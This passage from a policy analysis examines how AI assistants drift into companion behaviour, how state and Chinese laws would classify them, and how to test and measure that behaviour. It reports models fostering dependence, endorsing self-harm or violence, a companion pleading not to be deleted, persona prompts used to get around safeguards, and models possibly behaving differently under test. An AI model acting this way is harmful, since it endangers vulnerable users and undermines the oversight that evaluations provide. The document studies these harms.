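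Intent would then depend on how the change came about. If the developer had an AI model rewrite its training data, the instructions it gave that model would be good evidence of intent. In the warmth experiment, the instructions specified replies in the voice of "someone's closest and most supportive friend". A company that wrote this would find it hard to deny that it wanted a friend-like product. A company that had only trained on user ratings, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, could argue that it wanted better answers and got a friendlier assistant by accident, at least until its own tests showed the change.

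A's developer also operates the app, so it is responsible for the app's behavior. But product C runs on the same weights, so an update could cause the garden shop's assistant, Sam, to start asking customers how they are feeling. The shop would still be Sam's operator, and under S9051B it could be liable for what Sam writes to a 15-year-old, even though it made no change and never intended to offer companionship. A shop in this position should ask its supplier for notice of updates and the option to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

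### When a third party tunes an open model

For product B, responsibility is fairly clear because the same business tuned the model and runs the app, which makes it the operator under state chatbot laws. The open model's developer generally has no operator duties. The affectionate dialogues are strong evidence of purpose.

The legal status is less clear if a business tunes the model for something else. Suppose a business trains an open model to be an encouraging fitness coach, and the coach also starts asking users about loneliness. A capability definition would probably cover the coach, as it would have covered a chatbot built on the untuned model. Under section 1700, the business could point to the coach's exercise plans and argue that it never designed a companion. A purpose-based law would be the least likely to cover the coach.

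A gap in responsibility can also arise when one party fine-tunes a model and another deploys it. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open model on romantic dialogues and posts the weights online, and a small company downloads them for its app. The hobbyist is far below the EU's one-third threshold and probably isn't an operator under the state laws, because they don't offer a chatbot to users. The company becomes the operator and is responsible for romantic behavior it didn't create. Its ignorance wouldn't help under SB 243, where only the chatbot's capabilities matter. Under the subjective reading of section 1700, the company might have a defense, even though the hobbyist plainly intended the behavior.

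When a company fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service, who has modified the model is less obvious. The European Commission decides this case by case and says control over the weights may be an important factor. If a dating company supplied the dialogues but product A's developer ran the training and kept the weights, the developer might count as the modifier under the EU guidelines. Under the state laws, the dating company would still be the operator of the chatbot it offered to users.

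## How persona prompts, memory and long conversations change an assistant's behavior

A dating company doesn't have to fine-tune product A's model to get a companion out of it. A page of instructions may be enough, because a language model's reply depends on the text it reads as well as on its weights. Each time a user sends a message, the app puts together one long text, which typically contains:

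- the system prompt, with the operator's instructions and any persona
- the user's own standing instructions, if the app allows them
- notes or excerpts that the app has saved from earlier conversations
- the current conversation, ending with the new message

The model then continues that text. Suppose a user writes, "I had an awful day." If the system prompt describes Sam, the garden shop's assistant, the reply might be "Did a delivery go wrong?" If it describes a boyfriend called Daniel, the same weights might produce "Come here and tell me everything."

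Chatting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. An app creates a memory by saving notes or searching old chats, then adding the results to the model's input. A single request can therefore shape every later conversation. If the app saves the note "wants me to be Daniel, her boyfriend," the assistant can start each new conversation as Daniel.

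Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, distinguish personality (human-like traits such as humor) from personalization (adaptation to one user's history and preferences). General assistants now offer both. Google lets people create a customized version of Gemini by describing a character, such as a gym buddy. Meta's assistant can detect that a user is vegan and use this in later recipes. New York's definition of a companion requires both memory, which is personalization, and unprompted questions about feelings, which are closer to personality.

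### Personas fade in long conversations

A persona prompt tends to lose influence as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that models can depart significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suspected cause is the system prompt's shrinking share of the text the model reads. For example, a 500-token persona makes up half of the text at 1,000 tokens and 1% at 50,000. Other researchers found that models eventually returned to their default way of responding. A long conversation could therefore make product B, the companion app, act less like a companion unless the app keeps repeating the persona.

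The persona's location also matters. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over users' messages, although models don't do so reliably. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a failure in which a persona lost its place in the system prompt but remained visible in the conversation. The paper tests separately whether the conversation seems to recover and whether the model actually plays the persona again. Lawyers may also care where the persona appears, because the operator usually writes the system prompt, while a persona that appears only in the conversation probably came from the user.

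### The Assistant Axis

Product A has no boyfriend persona, but it has a default character, which can also drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of character inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers asked each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts per character, giving 1,200 answers per character. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't played the part and averaged its activations over the rest. They also averaged its activations over answers it gave in its normal character.

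The researchers then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the normal character almost at the consultant end. They also calculated a closely related direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average activation across the other characters from the average in the normal character. Persona vectors are calculated in the same way.

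Lu and colleagues tested what moves a model along this axis by having other AI models play users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each and no system prompt. The tested models stayed close to their normal character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted much further when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness.

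The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, and Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. In one conversation, practical questions brought a model back to its assistant range after a role-play. Someone who talks to product A about a divorce and then asks for help with a spreadsheet might therefore see it behave somewhat like a companion and then like an assistant within ten minutes.

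Some of the drifted replies would break New York's rules for minors. One model told a simulated user who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever," and didn't encourage the user to contact anyone else. Another endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind.

The axis measures distance from the assistant character, so it can't specifically detect companionship. A model playing a pirate is also far from the assistant. When the researchers pushed two models that had not yet been trained as assistants toward the assistant end, the models more often described themselves in supportive roles such as therapist. This suggests that a caring manner is partly built into the default character.

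Lu and colleagues also tried to limit the drift, using a method they call activation capping. Let h be an activation, v the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ the lowest position allowed:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the activation is at 7 on the axis, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the activation is at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of v and raises the activation to 5.

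In the two models the researchers report on, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safeguards, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When they replayed the emotional conversations with capping, the models were still supportive but suggested that the user also turn to other people.

These results come from open, non-frontier models and simulated users. Capping, like persona vectors, requires access to a model's internals. A capped model still took on a persona when asked, so Product A with capping could presumably still play Daniel, though Daniel might suggest calling a friend more often.

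Fifteen turns is also short compared with some real sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found drift, although Lu and colleagues' models had stayed fairly steady while coding. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary didn't reliably reset them, but a single reminder moved every model back toward its assistant behavior.

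OpenAI has said it is working to strengthen safeguards in long conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later reported over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. In another post, OpenAI says that recognizing risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge because the signs can be spread across many messages.

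### Relationships that began with other tasks

Many people who describe a relationship with a chatbot weren't looking for one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. About one post in six explained how the relationship began. Of all posts, 10.2% described an unintentional start and 6.5% described deliberately seeking a companion. So about 61% of the posts that gave an origin described an unplanned start, most often while using the chatbot for a practical task.

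The posts mentioned relationships with ChatGPT far more often (36.7%) than with the companion services Character.AI (2.6%) and Replika (1.6%). The difference partly reflects where people post, because Replika users have their own community.

Members also do much of the design work themselves. They write custom instructions, save a description of the companion's style to reuse when it starts to sound different, and complain when a reply is too sterile. One user planned to have the assistant pick random values for a character's mood, health and sleep before each chat.

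The study can't show how common this is among ChatGPT users. The community welcomes positive accounts, and its members may prefer to tell a story of accidental love. When a second AI model repeated the classification, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) found that just 45% of 5,504 posts in eight companion communities concerned the writer's own relationship, so post counts don't measure the number of relationships. But the Reddit accounts do show that a relationship can develop even when the user didn't ask for a companion at the start.

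### A small share of a very large number

AI companies can measure companionship across all their users, and they find it makes up a small share of use. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analyzed about 4.5 million conversations with adults. It classified 2.9% as affective, a category that includes personal advice and coaching, and less than 0.5% as companionship or role-play. Longer coaching or counseling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, which fits the Reddit accounts.

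OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Counting messages by topic gives higher figures. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were about games and role-play.

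The companies' 2026 publications don't update the shares for companionship. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations sought personal guidance, but that category includes careers and money, so the figure can't be compared with the earlier 2.9%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers users' ages, countries and work tasks.

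ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users when OpenAI made its estimate, so 0.15% of them would be 1.2 million people a week. If 20% of a companion app's users were equally attached, the app would need 6 million weekly users to match that. Few companion apps are that large. Replika had more than 30 million registered users by August 2024, according to Pataranutaporn and colleagues, but that count includes people who have stopped using it.

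OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures considerably because the behavior is so rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of attached users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 800 million people, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million and wrongly flag about 8 million.

Surveys give much larger numbers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Of these, 31% consider the chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of all adult internet users. The 27% is a broad group that includes many people who ask for advice on health or fitness.

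The survey and the companies' data can both be right, because a survey counts each person once, no matter how rarely they seek company. If 5% of users sought companionship in a tenth of their conversations, that would be 0.5% of all conversations. An operator that wants to show companionship is marginal will therefore prefer to count conversations, while a regulator will prefer to count people. New York's phrase "with a user" favors counting people, but Anthropic's study didn't analyze individual users.

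Averages also hide outcomes among the heaviest users. In a controlled study with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that people who used a chatbot for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, as did those who saw it as a friend that could fit into their personal life. The study couldn't establish that the chatbot caused these outcomes.

### The lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it offered to help write his suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

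The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google in March 2026. According to NPR, Gavalas died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with Gemini, and the suit alleges that Gemini also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google responded that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, alleging that its negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old and to mental health harms.

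Claims of negligence or defective design depend on what a company did and what harm followed, so the families don't have to prove that ChatGPT or Gemini is a companion chatbot under any statute. Raine and Gavalas also died before New York's and California's companion chatbot laws took effect.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry that included both kinds of product. Fortune (2025) reports that the FTC wrote to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's parent company. The agency asked, among other things, how they had evaluated the safety of their chatbots "when acting as companions". This wording describes a role that a chatbot can take on, so the FTC could put the same question to OpenAI and Character.AI. The FTC could leave open when that role begins because it was only requesting information, but a law that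 imposed duties on chatbots acting as companions would have to define it.

### From job applications to a boyfriend

Suppose an early version of product A has no memory, and a user called Maya asks it for help with job applications. The developer then adds memory, but Maya still talks only about jobs. Next, she tells A to play her boyfriend, Daniel, and to ask every evening how she feels, and it does. A month later, A's memory includes Daniel's character, and A has begun to ask about her feelings at other times too.

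| Test | 1. No memory | 2. Memory added | 3. Maya asks for Daniel | 4. A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (capability) | Human-like replies, and arguably able to meet social needs | Can now sustain a relationship too, so probably covered | No change | No change |
| New York section 1700 (behavior) | No limb clearly met | Memory limb probably met | Personal dialogue begins, but Maya requested the emotional questions | All three behaviors occur with Maya, but "designed to" is disputable |
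| China's Measures (behavior) | No emotional interaction | No emotional interaction | Emotional interaction, perhaps not yet sustained | Sustained, so probably covered |
| GUARD Act, as introduced (purpose) | Adaptive replies, but "designed to encourage or facilitate" is disputable | Little change | Little change, since Maya isn't the designer | Stronger case if the developer knows of such use and builds for it |
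| New York S9051B (conduct rule) | Covered | Covered, and using old personal matters may break the ban | Daniel probably breaks the ban | More likely breaches |

The last row assumes that the operator hasn't checked Maya's age. If the operator has confirmed that she is an adult, S9051B lets it offer her Daniel.

A's status under the California definition probably changes at the second step, when the developer adds a feature while Maya is still writing job applications. Under New York's section 1700, the behavior that determines A's status appears at the fourth step, although the company has done nothing new. Compute thresholds are irrelevant at every step because none involves training.

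### Four roles behind one persona

A persona can involve at least four parties: the user who talks to it, its author, the platform that offers the chatbot and the developer that trained the model. One company or person often has several of these roles. The gallery in the table is a hypothetical feature that lets product A's users publish personas for others.

| Role | Product A, Maya's own persona | Product A, persona from a gallery | Product B (companion app) | Product C (shop bot) |
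|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Maya | Maya | App customer | Shop customer |
| Persona author | Maya | Another user | The small business | The shop |
| Platform | A's developer | A's developer | The small business | The shop |
| Model developer | A's developer | A's developer | The open model's developer | A's developer |

State chatbot laws generally treat the platform as the operator. Someone who writes a persona for the platform's gallery doesn't make the chatbot available, so they probably have no operator duties, even if thousands of people use the persona. They would become an operator if they ran their own website for the persona using a rented model.

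A platform that hosts personas written by its users might rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That protection seems stronger for a persona's description, which a user wrote, than for its replies, which the platform's own system generated. If the platform recommends romantic personas on its home page, that is also evidence of the platform's own purpose.

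Model developers have fewer duties under these laws than their influence might suggest. Anthropic attributes its low rate of romantic and sexual role-play, under 0.1% of conversations, partly to training that discourages it. Product A's developer could train its model the same way, which would affect every shop that rents the model.

### Should a user's own prompt count?

Operators of general assistants have a good argument that a user's prompt should not change their legal status. Product A's operator didn't write Daniel and can't personally review 50 million conversations a day. If one prompt could change an operator's status, Maya could impose duties that affect 100 million other users. One customer could likewise put the garden shop's customer service exclusion in California at risk by prompting Sam to act as Daniel. Maya may also be a novelist who wants dialogue for a character. Anthropic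 excluded conversations about creating content from its count because people in them were using Claude as a tool.

The argument is weaker when many people make the same request. The operator decides how its model responds to requests to play a partner and can measure how often users make them. If one in 1,000 of A's users asked for this and A agreed 90% of the time, it would play a partner for 90,000 people. The operator could have predicted this and trained the model to respond differently. Ignoring user prompts altogether would also let product B's owner remove the persona from its app and invite customers to paste in their own.

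Some of the relationships described in the Reddit accounts grew out of months of ordinary conversation. In those cases, there may be no single prompt that turned the assistant into a companion, and so no clear way to separate the user's contribution from the system's.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by defining a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. That definition works well for studying harm, but in law it would make an operator's status depend on what individual users get from their conversations, which the operator often can't know.

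Under a more workable rule, one user's prompt would not change the whole product's status, but the system's usual response to common, foreseeable requests would count toward it. Legislators could also make some duties depend on the assistant's relationship with each user. Once A had acted as Maya's partner for some time, its operator would have to give her the reminders and crisis protections that a companion app gives its users. Nothing would change for someone who only used A to draft letters.

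This would require automated monitoring of private conversations, which would sometimes get things wrong. In New York, a mistake might only trigger an unnecessary reminder, but under Connecticut's ban it could block a 15-year-old from using a homework tool.

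## How to test whether a system shows the listed behavior

If a chatbot's legal status depends on its usual behavior, someone has to measure that behavior. The table gives a six-step procedure and shows how much New York's two companion laws and China's Measures leave for the tester to decide.

| Step | What the tester has to choose | What the laws settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn each limb into test items | What counts as "unprompted" or "personal" | Section 1700 lists three behaviors but doesn't define these words |
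| 2. Choose users and lengths | Ages, needs, number of messages and days | S9051B protects under-18s; China requires sustained interaction but sets no duration |
| 3. Run the conversations | Simulated users, volunteers or real customers | Nothing |
| 4. Label the replies | Human or model judges | Nothing |
| 5. Estimate a rate | Whether to count conversations, users or products | Very little beyond section 1700's phrase "with a user" |
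| 6. Compare it with a cutoff | The cutoff and the margin of error | No minimum rate; S9051B covers outputs "at any point" |

California's SB 243 needs only part of this procedure, because a single success can establish a capability.

### Turning legal wording into test items

A good test item is a question about a transcript that different readers would answer in the same way. "Does the chatbot simulate a relationship?" is too vague. For New York's limb on emotional questions, an item could count a reply only if it meets three conditions:

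- the reply asks about the user's feelings
- the user hasn't mentioned feelings or requested such questions
- the reply would have dealt with the user's message just as well without the question

Under this item, "How are you holding up?" counts if product A, the general assistant, adds it after moving a meeting because of a funeral, but not if the user has written about crying all day. A regulator could reasonably treat the funeral itself as a prompt, which would lower A's measured rate. The tester should settle such questions before seeing any results. Otherwise, either side could pick the wording that suits it.

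To test memory, a tester could mention ten personal facts and count how many the system brings up in a later session. To test personal dialogue, the tester could record whether the user or the system raised the personal subject in each session. The tester should use the same simulated user for all three tests, since the law seems to require that a system show all three behaviors with one person.

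Research on harm can supply more test items. Knox and colleagues list anxious attachment as a harmful trait, and cite Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion that described itself as hurt. A tester could say they plan to delete the app and see whether the chatbot objects. This test would be more useful for S9051B, which bans claims of human feelings, than for section 1700.

### Tests with a single message

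The quickest way to test a system is to send it one message and judge the reply. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with AI to list user behaviors, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote most of the 368 test messages, which covered 31 behaviors. The researchers collected one reply to each message from Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and had another model, Qwen-3, judge the replies.

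All four models reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love or friendship, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed something like depression. A single overall score would not show that difference.

INTIMA covers at most one of New York's three behaviors, because a single reply can't show whether a chatbot remembers a user or keeps up a personal dialogue. It is a poor test of the remaining behavior, asking unprompted questions about feelings. Many of its messages are emotional, and such a question in reply to an emotional message isn't clearly unprompted.

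### Longer conversations

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tests for 14 human-like behaviors, including empathy, claims to have a body and references to a friendship with the user. In its test, AnthroBench, a language model plays the user in 960 five-turn conversations covering friendship, life coaching, career advice and general planning. The simulated users are friendly and don't try to provoke bad behavior.

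The four models tested, all from 2024, behaved much alike. First-person pronouns and validation of the user each appeared in over half of every model's messages, and human-like behavior was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed those appearances.

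A newer test, *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), had ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play companion characters matched to simulated users. The study attempted 1,300 conversations with each model at each of four lengths. A judge checked each completed conversation for a particular harmful behavior, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm.

| Turns in the conversation | Average share of unsafe conversations |
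|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 28.1% |

Among the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 84% did so after the first reply. Failure rates also differed widely between behaviors. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall rate, 3.8%, but failed in 27% of conversations about infidelity. Because the models were playing companions, these results apply more to products like B, the companion app, than to a general assistant.

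*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how a general assistant turns into a companion. Its four simulated users, including a student who asks about homework and a recently widowed man who makes small talk, start with ordinary requests. In some conversations the user then treats the chatbot as human, becomes attached to it, depends on it for decisions, or does all three. In a control condition, the user does none of these.

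The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models and scored seven behaviors from 0 (sets boundaries) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). One behavior is introducing emotional content the user didn't ask for, which is close to New York's criterion. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older fast version of Grok. When users escalated in all three ways, every model except the two Claude models scored significantly higher than in the control condition.

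Twelve turns is still very short compared with months of daily use. In a single 36-turn trial, the older Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved" and supported the user's choice to live entirely for the model. One trial can't establish a rate, but it suggests the shorter conversations understate the problem.

### Choosing the simulated user

The choice of user can affect the results as much as the choice of chatbot. In CoMPASS, the user keeps escalating even when the chatbot resists. In CompanionSafe, the user model is told which harmful behavior to provoke, and Liao and colleagues chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for this role after it produced the most failures in a comparison. These are pressure tests, closer to the elicitation that capability definitions call for, so a 28% failure rate doesn't mean that 28% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

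New York's criterion on emotional questions requires the opposite approach. If a simulated user begs for affection, the chatbot's questions about feelings are arguably prompted, so the simulated user should talk about everyday matters and give the chatbot a chance to bring up feelings itself. The control condition in CoMPASS does this best, but it has only 20 conversations per model.

Singh and colleagues also decided against simulating a minor, partly because judges might have scored the same reply differently if the user were a child. That was sensible for comparing models, but it means their results provide little evidence about how models behave with minors, the group that S9051B protects.

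A tester also has to decide how to combine different kinds of conversation. Suppose product A asks unprompted emotional questions at these rates:

| Type of conversation | Share of A's real use | Rate of emotional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | 95% | 0.05% |
| Personal advice | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 1% | 30% |

A's overall rate would be 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.04 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.43%. A tester who simulated equal numbers of each type would get about 11%, 25 times as high. The tester can measure the rates in the last column in a laboratory but has to get the shares of real use from the operator's records.

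### Human and model judges

If reading a conversation takes five minutes, one person needs 250 hours to label 3,000 of them. Most researchers therefore use language models as judges and compare the models' labels with human labels on a smaller sample. Human labelers often disagree with one another, and when they do, the comparison is not informative.

For AnthroBench, three people labeled each of 924 exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.62 for claims of a personal history but only 0.11 for empathy. For explicit references to a relationship with the user, raters agreed 96% of the time, yet alpha was just 0.10. The behavior was rare, and two raters who each picked 2% of messages at random would also agree 96% of the time. If a company reports "96% agreement"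 on a rare behavior, that may therefore be little evidence that its raters can identify the behavior reliably.

The model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but people don't agree much about empathy. Legal items should therefore be as concrete as possible. For example, it is easier to determine whether a reply contains a question about feelings than whether it is empathetic.

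Liao and colleagues report much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.95 between their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and human labels (kappa also corrects for chance). The task was easier, since the judge only had to detect whether a conversation contained one specified harmful behavior.

Agreement among model judges can be misleading. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), two model judges ranked chatbots almost identically, with a concordance of 0.97 out of 1, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.55 with the human ranking. When *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's labels with a panel of three judges, the judges gave three different answers in only about 1.6% of judgments. This suggests they were consistent, but they could still share the same mistake. A judge may also favor models from its own family, a problem that *CompanionBench* (2026) raises about tests with a single judge.

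CoMPASS shows how much a legal test could depend on the choice of judge model. Scores from its two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.80 across all conversations, but they led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between escalating and ordinary conversations. Claude gave a zero to 52% of replies, and GPT-5.2 to 9%. In the control condition, the average score was 0.29 from Claude and 1.21 from GPT-5.2. If a law set the cutoff at 1, the average model would pass when judged by Claude and fail when judged by GPT-5.2 on the same transcripts.

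The judges did agree almost perfectly on the order of the eight models. Similarly, when Ibrahim and colleagues changed the model that played the user, the frequencies of individual behaviors changed, but the order of the broad categories didn't. Current tests are therefore better at ranking than at measuring absolute levels, but a legal cutoff needs an absolute level. A regulator could reduce the problem by using the same judge and simulated user in every test, or by testing a reference chatbot alongside each product and setting the cutoff relative to the chatbot's results.

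Human judges also need clear instructions to record whether a behavior occurred, rather than whether they liked it, because opinions of similar behavior can differ. In *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby 2026), people who read simulated conversations rated chatbots that showed companionship behaviors as less likable and less trustworthy. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who had taken part in the conversations gave higher ratings to more relationship-seeking chatbots. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) records a behavior's presence separately from its severity, so that researchers can tell a rater who missed the behavior from one who thought it mild. It also checks its model judge against annotators with clinical training.

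### How many conversations?

As with a capability, finding no cases in n conversations doesn't prove that the true rate p is zero. Setting the chance of a clean result, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 conversations produce no case of the behavior, the rate could still be about 1%. For product A, which has 50 million conversations a day, that would be 500,000 cases daily. CoMPASS used 20 conversations in each model's control condition. If 20 conversations produce no case, the rate could be as high as 14%.

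The same equation gives the number of conversations a tester needs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, n is about 3,000. This assumes that the judge never misses a case.

They also assume that the conversations are independent, which they aren't if a few simulated users produce many of them. With m conversations per user and a correlation of r between conversations with the same user, the effective number is:

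effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In CoMPASS, the choice of persona explained about 3.1% of the random variation in overall scores. If the correlation between conversations with the same persona (r) were 0.031, and a tester ran 100 conversations with each of 30 personas, the 3,000 conversations would provide only as much information as about 740 independent ones. Writing more personas is usually better than rerunning the same ones.

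### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Judges make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1% of 10,000 conversations, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| | Behavior occurred | Behavior did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
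| Judge flags it | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Judge doesn't flag it | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. Someone who reported the share of flagged conversations as the rate would say 5.85%, nearly six times the truth. A standard formula corrects for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, which is 1%.

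The correction works only if the tester knows the judge's specificity very precisely. If the specificity were really 96%, the same 585 flags would imply a true rate of about 2.2%, and if it were 94%, the formula would give a negative number. Checking the judge on 500 harmless conversations isn't enough, because that leaves a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

For rare behaviors, a better approach is to have people read everything the judge flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. In this example, they would read the 585 flagged conversations and confirm 90 cases. The sample would give a rough idea of how many cases the judge missed. This takes far less work than reading all 10,000 conversations, but the readers still have to agree on what counts as the behavior.

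A judge that is accurate on single replies can still be inaccurate on whole conversations. If it correctly clears 95% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag at least one reply in 46% of harmless 12-turn conversations. A tester who wants a rate per conversation therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy per conversation.

### Comparing the rate with a cutoff

Suppose a regulator decided that a chatbot meets the emotion criterion in New York's definition if it asks unprompted emotional questions in more than 1% of conversations. A tester runs 1,000 conversations and confirms 15 cases, a rate of 1.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 2.5%, so the true rate could be on either side of the cutoff. With 45 cases in 3,000 conversations, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from 1.1% to 2.0%, entirely above the cutoff.

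In the first case, a regulator who had to show that the rate exceeds 1% would fail, and so would an operator who had to show that it doesn't. A law with a numerical cutoff should therefore also specify a confidence level and who bears the burden of proof. The intervals here account only for sampling error, and not for errors by the judge or a poor choice of simulated users, which may well have larger effects.

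### Laboratory tests and real conversations

Analyzing real conversations avoids the problem of unrealistic users and the possibility that a model will behave differently because it has detected a test. But operators hold most of the data. Anthis and colleagues note that outside researchers usually can't access the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to analyze their users' chats. Public collections exist, but their conversations are mostly short, often come from people testing the chatbot, and contain few companionship behaviors.

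Simulated conversations are easier to share and reproduce than real ones, and they contain no real person's private information. Anthis and colleagues released 2,240 of them, covering 13 companionship behaviors and three comparison conditions, but warn that such data may not match the mix of conversations in real use.

A regulator would need only a small number of real conversations. A random sample of 3,000 would be 0.006% of what product A handles in a day. The loss of privacy would still be serious for the people in the sample, because the conversations that matter most are about divorces, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Removing names might not hide the identity of someone who has described their job, town and illness.

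There are several ways to limit this cost:

- **Totals only.** The operator runs an agreed judge on its own servers and reports only the counts. No outsider reads anything, but the regulator has to trust the operator or send an auditor to check the software.
- **An auditor's sample.** An independent auditor reads a random sample at the operator's offices and takes away only the labels. This gives better evidence and is more intrusive.
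- **Donated chats.** Volunteers hand over their own histories. They have consented, but people who donate may differ from those who would rather nobody saw their chats.

Public reviews are an easier source of evidence. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, an evaluation of companion apps, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) searched 13,984 app store reviews for complaints and comments that matched what they had seen themselves. The differences between apps were similar in the reviews and in the researchers' own observations. Reviews can support a finding, but they can't show how often a behavior occurs, because most users never write a review.

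Combining the methods seems most practical. A laboratory test before launch can produce rates for each type of user. The operator's records can then supply the share of each type, and a small audited sample can show whether the simulated conversations were realistic. A small business like product B's owner may not be able to afford all of this, but with only 10,000 conversations a day, it also has much less to sample.

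### Conversation, user or product?

A rate per conversation doesn't show whether a behavior is spread across many users or concentrated in a few. Suppose product A asks an unprompted emotional question in 0.2% of conversations, and its regular users each have 300 conversations a year. If the questions are spread randomly, about 45% of those users will get at least one in a year, though seldom more than two. If all the questions go to 1% of users, those users will get one in every fifth conversation on average.

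Counting users fits New York's definition better than counting conversations, but it requires more data. A tester would need perhaps a month of each person's history, and even if none of 300 users had a case, the true rate could still be 1%, or a million of A's 100 million users. Reading a month of someone's private conversations is also far more intrusive than reading a single conversation. For S9051B, counting conversations may be more useful, at least if courts treat each one as a separate violation.

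Neither unit captures everything a product does. Rauh and colleagues examined five companion apps, Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, as they were in November 2025. A researcher followed a script through each app, from creating an account to buying and canceling a subscription, and recorded what happened after 4 and 25 hours away. Two people independently annotated most of each recording.

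Of the 575 annotations, 171 concerned human-like design. Of these, 67 were about the app's interface, 84 were about text or images from the model, and 20 could have been about either. Replika had a diary of what the companion had supposedly done while the user was away. Three of the apps awarded levels as the "relationship" progressed. When the researcher said they planned to delete Nomi, the companion asked them not to go and said it would miss them.

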